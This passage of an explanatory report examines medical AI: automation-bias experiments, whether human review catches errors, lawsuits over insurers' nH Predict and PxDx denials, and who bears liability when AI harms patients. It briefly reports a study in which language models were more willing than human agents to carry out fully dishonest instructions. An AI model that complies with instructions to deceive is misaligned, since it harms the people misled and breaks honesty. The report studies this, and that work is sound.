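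Some of the differences between these plans are factual. Software might predict better than a doctor whether the lump is cancerous or whether the patient will miss her appointment, and researchers could check its predictions later. But suppose two women have identical lumps, the same chance of cancer and the same prospects. One wants to know as soon as possible whether she has cancer, while the other would rather risk a later diagnosis than have a needle put into her lung. If an expert panel's answer key gives "biopsy" as correct, software that recommends a biopsy to both women will score 100%, even though the second would reject that plan.

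The panels in the management trial avoided this difficulty by giving credit for every plan they thought reasonable. That was a sensible way to compare how well people reasoned, but the scores cannot show which reasonable plan a patient should have. Researchers could instead treat each woman's own informed choice as the correct answer. Software might then learn to predict those choices well, but the right answer would still come from the woman, so a good prediction is no reason to skip asking her while she can still choose for herself.

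Most medical tasks involve both kinds of question. Even in retinal screening, someone had to decide how many human gradings were worth doing to detect one extra case before judging whether NEC's system or MONA's was better.

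## Whether human review keeps people in control

Most safeguards for medical AI assume that whoever signs off on a decision has made it. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany mostly saw themselves as making the decisions. One said they would need to have seen an AI's answers, "but I make the decision". However, three trainees recalled a case in which a language model's output had threatened to sway them strongly. Interviews can't show how often AI sways doctors, because a doctor who unknowingly accepts a wrong answer can't report it. Researchers can learn more by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

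### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she renews a lisinopril prescription because the software recommends it, although the patient's high potassium is on the same screen. She makes an error of omission if she never asks about ibuprofen because the software gave no warning.

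The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists in the experiment rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating beside each image, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

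| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, since right suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column. The researchers also made the suggestions wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. A better system would give wrong suggestions for fewer patients, but a radiologist who had just seen 200 correct suggestions might be even less prepared for the next wrong one.

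Experience gave readers more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, and the experts in the mammography experiment clearly were not.

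Warning doctors about the software may not be enough. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

Software could also show the basis for its predictions, so that doctors can see when it is unsound. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one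 that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The highlighting could have shown clinicians that a model was relying on irrelevant features, but most apparently did not use it that way.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% of the time with an AI's prediction. Adding an explanation, which highlighted the relevant areas, raised this only to 88.5%, and the gain was not statistically significant.

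### Wrong advice from language models

A language model's fluent, confident prose might make its errors harder to notice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its answers critically. One group received only correct advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for the second.

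So the training did not fully protect them. But the trial compared wrong advice only with right advice. Without a third group that received no advice, it could not show how much of the gap came from wrong advice doing harm and how much from right advice helping. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a study of 223 health professionals, incorrect recommendations lowered their accuracy well below what they achieved without AI.

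*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents received some wrong AI interpretations of breast images. It counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's mistake. This can exaggerate the effect, because a resident might have made the same mistake alone.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that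 they would have caught its mistakes, since the trial did not deliberately introduce any.

The results may differ partly because these doctors examined the patients themselves. People tend to defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to check. A doctor who has just talked to a patient can compare the software's suggestion with what she heard, whereas a doctor approving a list of refills may have only the software's own summary.

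Clinicians can also trust software too little. The Kenyan officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of their assistant's most serious warnings, although an expert panel found most of the advice sound. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, questions whether people and AI will reliably catch each other's errors.

### When review adds errors

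Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prescription is safe to renew, and gets 50 wrong. A doctor reviews every answer. She corrects 40% of the errors, leaving 30, but she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct answers, which adds an average of 28.5 errors. The total rises from 50 to 58.5, so patients would have been slightly better off without her review.

The numbers are invented, but a 40% correction rate is not unusually low. In the earlier Kenyan deployment, clinicians left 48 of 115 harmful suggestions (about 42%) out of their final notes.

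The condition for review to help is the reverse of the one for net harm in Emanuel's argument. If the AI gets a share e of cases wrong, and the reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong answers and f of its right ones, she removes more errors than she adds only when c × e > f × (1 − e), or

c / f > (1 − e) / e.

When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so for review to help, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The doctor in the example is only about 13 times as likely. Her review would help if she corrected more than 57% of the errors, or if she wrongly overturned fewer than about 2.1% of the correct answers. If the AI improved until it was wrong only 1% of the time, she would need a ratio of more than 99.

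There is an easier way to check whether review is helping. In a yes-or-no case, every time the doctor overrules the AI she either removes an error or creates one. Her review therefore reduces errors exactly when more than half of her overrides are right. In the example she makes 48.5 overrides and 20 are right, or 41%. A clinic could discover this by looking into the overrides alone, without rechecking the 951.5 answers that she approved. (A lower share is enough if the errors she removes are worse than the ones she creates.)

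She might also do more good by reviewing fewer cases. Suppose the AI flags 100 cases as uncertain, and these contain 30 of its 50 errors. If the doctor reviews only those cases and her rates stay the same, she corrects 12 errors and adds about two, so the total falls from 50 to about 40. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Her rates might also be worse for these cases, since cases that are difficult for the AI may be difficult for her too.

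A reviewer who approves everything leaves the number of errors at 50. She does less damage than the more conscientious doctor in the example, but the clinic is paying for a review that protects nobody. Patients may think a doctor has checked their treatment, and the reviewer may take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

### Loss of skill

To correct an AI's mistakes, a doctor has to be able to do the task herself, and she may get worse at it if she always has help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months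 after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. But the study was observational, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Critics pointed out that the clinics' workload had also grown, from 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it, and doctors in a hurry find fewer adenomas. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than they had found before it was introduced, which suggests that something besides dependence on AI had changed.

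The study therefore gives reason to worry that AI erodes skill, but does not prove it. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it. It might also distinguish lost skill from lost attention, since a doctor who expects the software to point out growths may look less carefully.

The problem could be worse for trainees, who may never acquire the skill. The very experienced readers who ignored the false aneurysms had presumably learned to read scans without AI. A hospital that relies on such readers to check its software will eventually need to train their replacements.

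### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The doctors in these experiments were free to disagree with the software, but employees may not be if their employer rewards them for agreeing. This is a central allegation in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer.

In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, went into hospital with a fractured leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a form of Medicare that private insurers run. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered by a critic of the industry, reports that the plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate became the lead plaintiff in a suit filed in November 2023.

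The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool developed by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth later bought. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. An insurer could reasonably use this prediction to plan a patient's return home, but the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let it override doctors' judgement about when care should end. They also allege that the company limited employees' freedom to depart from the tool's predictions, and disciplined or dismissed those who missed its targets, according to WSFL's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*.

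HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have had almost no discretion. If it applied to the average stay, they could have extended one patient's care only by shortening another's.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. A naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of the substantive allegations but admits that Lokken's plan did not cover the services he received after the denial.

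The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is misleading. The plaintiffs base it on the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed, and they allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among denials that weren't appealed could be much lower. It could still be high, because some patients with strong cases were too ill to appeal.

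Better figures come from a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 companies in June 2024. PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95%* (2026) says that the companies denied 12% of requests, patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, the companies reversed about 171, and nobody appealed about 820.

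At least one denial in six was therefore overturned on appeal, which is a serious problem whatever the cause. But these figures do not show that AI is to blame. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials that naviHealth had processed, only slightly more than the 95% for all the companies together. The reversal rate alone therefore gives little reason to think naviHealth's denials were worse than others.

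No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. The judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims in February 2025 but allowed them to argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which specified how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over internal documents, including performance evaluations and pay records for medical directors and care coordinators, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's. These records could show whether employees who disagreed with nH Predict were penalised. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a class of patients. The case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

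Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over nH Predict. Its spokesman told Louisville Public Media, in *Lawsuit claims Humana uses AI to deny necessary health care services* (2023), that the company keeps a "human in the loop" and that only physician medical directors make adverse decisions. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that people control the decisions, because a physician can sign every denial without a real chance to refuse.

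### Cigna and PxDx

The insurer Cigna used a process called PxDx to deny claims for payment when a treatment did not match pre-set criteria. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* recounts a 2023 report by the news organisation ProPublica, which cited documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would have taken 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

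The plaintiffs who sued Cigna in July 2023 allege that doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening any patient files, so the 1.2-second average may not be time spent looking at each file. If doctors did this, choosing the criteria was the real decision, and the doctors approved its results for a whole class of patients. Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the people suing it misunderstand how the process works. In its formal answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

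Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx kept this promise because doctors used it to make the denials. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

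That ruling concerned what the promise means. As courts must at this stage, Drozd assumed that most of the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, including the 1.2-second figure. He decided one factual question, in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that three of the plaintiffs had received none. Those three offered no contrary evidence, so Drozd found that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. He also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for payment of the benefits themselves.

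The remaining plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that an earlier order set the trial for November 2027 and that another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

A batch denial can be reasonable. If a plan plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may add nothing by reading 1,000 files that all list that diagnosis. But the billing codes could be wrong, or a patient might have a condition that justifies an exception. In those cases the promised decision by a medical director would matter to the patient, and Cigna could not keep that promise unless someone opened the file.

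### Remedies for nominal review

One way to keep a reviewer's judgement independent is to have her record it before she sees the AI's answer. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, had 50 doctors watch a video of a patient with chest pain, answer questions about the case, and then reconsider after seeing advice from GPT-4. Answering first evidently did not stop the doctors from accepting good advice, since their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman.

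Answering before seeing the AI's answer may not protect people from bad advice, though. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident could therefore become surer of an answer without looking at the image again. Since everyone in both studies answered first, neither study can show whether this order leads to fewer mistakes than seeing the AI's answer from the start.

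Recording the first judgement also lets a clinic later count how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one, but it takes as long as working without AI. That time seems justified for a choice of cancer treatment. For refills, a clinic could record first judgements for only a random sample.

Limits on volume are easier to enforce. A rule that no doctor may approve more than 12 denials an hour would leave an average of five minutes for each, instead of 1.2 seconds. The case for such a limit is mostly common sense, since nobody can weigh a patient's history in a second. But it would not be enough, because the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment looked at each mammogram and still followed the wrong suggestions. A fixed limit also makes no allowance for answers that take much longer to check than others.

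Seeded test cases directly measure whether a reviewer catches errors. A clinic would add invented cases with wrong AI answers to a doctor's queue and remove them before they could affect anyone. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. The experiments on automation bias are in effect seeded tests, so they show that the method can expose a weak reviewer, but not that it would improve the reviewer's performance. The clinic would need a fair number of cases, because a doctor who catches 8 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. It would also have to plant correct answers that look suspicious, or a doctor could pass by overruling the AI whenever in doubt.

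Override rates are easy to audit because the software can record every disagreement, but the rate alone doesn't show whether review is useful. A doctor who has approved 5,000 recommendations in a row deserves a closer look, though she may be working with very good software. Suppose two doctors each review 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and each overrules the AI 50 times. The first doctor is right in 40 of her overrides and reduces the errors to 20, while the second is right in only 10 and increases them to 80. An auditor therefore has to find out which overrides were correct, ideally from a blood test or a later diagnosis rather than another doctor's opinion.

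Insurers' reviewers need a somewhat different audit, because the cases that matter most are the denials they confirmed. Appeals reveal some mistakes, but only for patients with the strength and knowledge to complain. An independent doctor could review 200 randomly chosen denials that nobody had appealed, without seeing the algorithm's prediction. If she would have approved care in 60 of those cases, the insurer would have good reason to think about 30% of its unchallenged denials were wrong, and it could start by paying for the care in those 60 cases.

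## Who is responsible when an AI decision harms a patient

It seems unfair to blame a reviewer who had no real chance to catch an AI's mistake. But the mistake still harmed a patient, who may want an explanation, an apology or money from someone.

### A mistaken treatment for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors disagree about how to treat the dangerously low blood pressure it can cause. They can give fluid through a drip, drugs called vasopressors that raise the pressure, or both. Researchers at Imperial College London built a system called the AI Clinician to recommend doses. It reads 48 items from a patient's record and makes a new recommendation every four hours, based on what happened to thousands of earlier patients. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) use the system to test traditional ideas about blame in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. At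 the time, the AI Clinician was still a proof of concept that its developers had tested only on past records.

Suppose a hospital did use it to treat a man of 70. His electronic record is misleading about his fluid balance, so the system recommends more fluid, although anyone at the bedside could see he already has too much fluid in his body. His doctor, who has 14 patients that night, approves the dose from her screen. Fluid fills his lungs and he dies.

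Whether she deserves blame depends on the traditional conditions of control and knowledge. Habli and colleagues add that she is not excused if she lost control through recklessness or lacked knowledge through negligence.

The doctor controlled the final order, but she couldn't change how the system weighed the man's data, and she didn't know why it recommended more fluid. Habli and colleagues think doctors in her position face a dilemma. If they work out the right treatment themselves every time, the system adds little. If they accept its advice blindly, they have even less control and knowledge.

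This dilemma seems a little too stark. The doctor could have examined the man for swelling and listened to his lungs without recalculating the dose. If the hospital had told her that the system can miss fluid overload, her ignorance would have been negligent. If nobody told her, and the hospital gave her 14 patients because the system was supposed to save time, much of the blame belongs to the people who planned her shift.

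The developers chose the system's data, so they could have foreseen that some fluid losses would be missing from it. But they couldn't anticipate every patient, and many of the system's outputs are opaque even to them. Safety engineers would have had to argue in advance, in a document called a safety case, that the system was acceptably safe. It would go out of date as treatments changed and doctors adapted to the software. Habli and colleagues conclude that none of these people robustly meets the traditional conditions for being responsible for the AI's decision. They would include developers and safety engineers in judgements about blame, and they want the safety case to be updated with data from real use.

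### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, because one of them could have predicted and controlled its behaviour. Matthias argued that this no longer works for machines that learn. A learning machine follows rules it acquired from data rather than rules its makers wrote, so sometimes nobody can predict what it will do. If blame requires control and knowledge, nobody deserves blame for the result. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines and accepting harms that its usual ideas of responsibility could not cover.

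However, people can often foresee that a system will make errors even if they can't foresee a particular one. Suppose the sepsis system gives dangerous advice to 1% of patients, and a hospital uses it for 500 patients a year. The hospital can't tell in advance which patients will receive dangerous advice, but the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. Patients can fairly ask whoever installed the system to justify accepting that risk.

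The hospital might have a good answer, for instance that doctors working alone gave dangerous treatment to 3% of similar patients. In that case the man's death might be nobody's fault, just as nobody is at fault when a patient dies from a penicillin allergy that no one could have known about. It would be more troubling if the hospital had never measured the error rate, but then the hospital might be to blame for negligence.

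When responsibility is diffused in the way Bleher and Braun describe, each person may leave the problem to the others, as bystanders sometimes do in an emergency. One remedy is to assign duties before anything goes wrong. A hospital could name a doctor to check every week for patients who received too much fluid, and authorize her to switch the system off. If she ignored a run of such cases, people could blame her in the ordinary way, because she had the duty, the information and the power to act.

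She would need all three. If a hospital names a "responsible clinician" who can't switch the system off, it has only chosen whom to blame if the system harms a patient.

### When clinicians absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator can take the blame for an accident and so protect the technology, even if they had little control over the system. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Elish thinks public accounts focused too much on the pilots' errors and too little on how automation had left them unprepared to take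 over.

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that companies selling medical AI leave clinicians responsible for advice they can't reliably check. They quote an IBM consultant who insisted that Watson makes recommendations and does not decide what a doctor should do. On that view, the doctor is the only person left to blame if a recommendation harms someone. Yet companies promise that these systems can find things in the data that doctors can't. A doctor who can't reproduce the system's reasoning has no reliable way to tell when it is wrong, and refusing its advice might also be a mistake.

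Smith and colleagues distinguish prospective responsibility (a duty to look after someone) from retrospective responsibility (accountability for failing in that duty). They argue that a company that sets out to influence a patient's treatment takes on a duty of care much as a clinician does. If it breaches that duty, it should be accountable for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, provided it acted voluntarily. Companies choose to sell their systems, but clinicians may have less choice about using them. A national body might recommend a system, the hospital might buy it, the doctor's insurer might expect her to use it, and the patient might ask for it.

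Smith and colleagues argue that it matters who is held responsible, even if the patient receives compensation and the doctor's employer usually pays it. They say that a lawsuit can harm a doctor personally and professionally even if she pays nothing, and that a company that never pays for its errors has less reason to prevent them.

They also consider the objection that the doctor in charge is there to spot bad advice. They reply that she can question a colleague about his reasoning, but not an opaque system. They concede that their argument would be weaker if AI systems could explain themselves adequately, though they doubt this will happen.

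Their argument is convincing when a doctor has no practical way to check the advice. It is less convincing when a doctor renews lisinopril while the patient's high potassium is on the same screen, because she can see that the advice is wrong without understanding the software. The argument also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the doctor, the company and the hospital.

The hospital's share of responsibility could be large. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys an accurate, fast system and has its physicians work as "controllers" who only approve or flag the system's output. Because reviewing takes less time than diagnosing, the clinic also gives each physician more patients. Most physicians would probably end up accepting whatever the system suggested. Giorgetti and colleagues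 warn that the physician could then become what Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", who faces legal claims that should fall partly on the manufacturer or on the hospital that designed the work.

### Handing over a tragic choice

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes be glad if nobody is responsible for an AI's decision. His argument concerns moral delegation, in which people hand over a choice that involves a value judgement, along with some of the responsibility for it.

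Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed, and there are equally good reasons to give it to either. Whoever decides will leave one of them without it, and may feel guilty for years despite having done nothing wrong. Danaher describes three ways of dealing with such a tragic choice. People can pretend that it has a correct answer, which is dishonest. They can ask someone to accept full responsibility, which may be admirable but can do that person real harm. Or they can delegate the choice. Delegating it to another person only moves the burden, but delegating it to a machine might mean that nobody has to bear it. Danaher considers this relief a real benefit to weigh against the drawbacks of delegation, but doesn't claim that delegating to a machine is always best.

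Some evidence suggests that the burden is real. In a 2009 article also called *Tragic Choices*, Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar studied parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the United States the parents had usually made the decision, while in France the doctors had. The American parents tended to have more negative feelings about what had happened, and laboratory studies with imagined cases gave similar results. But people who had made the choice did not generally wish they had given it up. This is awkward for Danaher, because someone can find a decision very painful and still think it was theirs to make.

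The main objection to Danaher is that the burden is part of taking the patient seriously. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console the driver, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. By the same reasoning, a doctor who denies someone the last bed ought to find it hard. In feeling distress, she acknowledges that the patient's life mattered, and she may also be moved to campaign for more beds. If software allocated the beds every night, the staff might get used to the shortage.

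Danaher could reply that a doctor who didn't make the choice can still acknowledge the loss by sitting with the family, explaining how the hospital allocates beds and grieving with them. This seems right, and it suggests that patients need someone to take the loss seriously more than they need someone to feel guilty.

But the hospital may not need AI for this. If the reasons are equally good, drawing lots would relieve the doctor just as well, and the family could understand how it worked. If the reasons are not equal, the software needs a rule for ranking the patients, such as preferring the younger one. Somebody has to choose that rule and can be asked to defend it, so the responsibility moves to people who may never meet either patient. Hospitals already do something similar when a committee writes a triage policy so that no doctor has to invent one on the spot. Software might apply the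 policy more consistently, but the committee would still be responsible for it.

### Delegation and dishonesty

Moral distance can also make it easier to behave badly. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

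About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give the machine explicit rules about what to report, about 75% were honest. Other participants only set a goal by choosing how far the machine should favour profit over accuracy, so they could ask for more profit without telling the machine to lie. Only 12% to 16% of them were honest. In another part of the study, people wrote instructions for language models and human agents. They did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the models were much more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

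These results transfer only partly to medicine. The participants played for small sums and risked neither harming a patient nor losing a professional licence. A doctor who asks software for the right dose of fluid usually gains nothing from a wrong answer, so the experiments give little reason to expect her to be dishonest. The experiments are more relevant to a hospital or insurer that profits from giving less care. Its managers could tell a system to reduce spending on rehabilitation without saying whose treatment should stop. They could give human staff the same vague instruction, but some might refuse.

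The experiments therefore support looking for responsibility among the people who set a system's goals. Requiring managers to state in writing which patients should lose care, and why, would put them in a position more like the participants who had to write explicit rules. That might make them more honest, though nobody seems to have tested it in a hospital.

### Malpractice and product liability

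A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the injury. Courts rely on expert witnesses to say what a competent doctor would have done. As W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen described in a 2019 *JAMA* article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, this creates an odd incentive, because a doctor's liability depends mainly on whether she gave standard care and less on whether the AI was right. Four kinds of case in which a patient is harmed follow from their reasoning.

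| What the AI recommended | What the doctor did | Is she likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which was right | Rejected it | Yes |
| Standard care, which was wrong for this patient | Followed it | No |
| Unusual care, which was right | Rejected it and gave standard care | No |
| Unusual care, which was wrong | Followed it | Yes |

The safest course for the doctor is therefore to use AI to confirm what she would have done anyway. This protects patients from some bad advice, but it also discourages doctors from following good but unusual advice. The incentive may weaken if most competent doctors come to follow a system's advice. Following it may then become standard care, and a doctor who refuses may have to explain why.

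Product liability concerns defects in a product rather than the conduct of the person using it. In the United States, a patient can sue a manufacturer over an unsafe design or a missing warning. But courts there have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, and a medical manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. If page 40 of the sepsis system's manual mentions fluid overload, that line might therefore help the manufacturer defend itself and weaken the defense of a doctor who never read it.

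A hospital can also be liable, for example if it chooses equipment carelessly. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system that missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it. Hospitals used the model as decision support, so the FDA had not cleared it and checking it was left to the hospitals. A hospital could have compared the model's alerts with its own past cases before relying on it. No individual doctor would have seen enough cases to notice the problem quickly.

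To bring any of these claims, a patient needs to know what the software did. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* warns that if a hospital can't reconstruct which version of a model ran and what it recommended, a court can't determine what caused the harm. It also cites a survey by the World Health Organization's European office in which only four countries reported having standards on who is liable when an AI system makes an error.

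### The AMA's test

In the AMA (2026) survey, clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions that physicians said would build their trust in AI. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* reports that a year earlier, an AMA attorney described the association's general position that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk of poor performance. She said the prevailing view, however, held physicians responsible whenever they used AI.

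On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a brief proposing a test for liability in clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), accountability should depend on "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers would answer for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use AI, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

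The first two parts of the test closely resemble the philosophers' conditions of control and knowledge. The third adds a practical reason: liability should fall on people who can do something about the danger. Suppose the sepsis system makes 20,000 recommendations a year. If doctors spent three extra minutes checking each one for fluid overload, they would spend 1,000 hours a year and still miss some cases on busy nights. The developer might spend a week changing the software so that it won't recommend more fluid until a nurse has recorded whether the patient is swollen. If only doctors are liable, the developer has less reason to make that change.

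A contract can undo this division of responsibility. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Under such a clause, a hospital might promise to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. The vendor would then lose little from a defect, even if the law made it fully liable.

In a resolution on 9 November, AMA delegates sought protection for doctors who reject AI advice. They also wanted vendors, manufacturers or distributors, rather than physicians, to be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient, NewsBreak reports. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *1 big thing*, describe this as a campaign for federal and state legislation.

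The protection for doctors who reject advice is reasonable if it means only that rejecting an AI's advice is not negligent in itself. A broader protection would conflict with the AMA's own test. Suppose the software correctly warns that a patient is waterlogged, and the doctor gives more fluid without examining him. She had the authority, the information and the ability to prevent the harm, so by that test she should be accountable. A law that shielded her would make the patient bear the cost of her mistake. (The liability terms in the Cicero Institute's model bill instead mostly concern the company that provides the AI and the physician it names as medical director.)

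### The European Union's new rules

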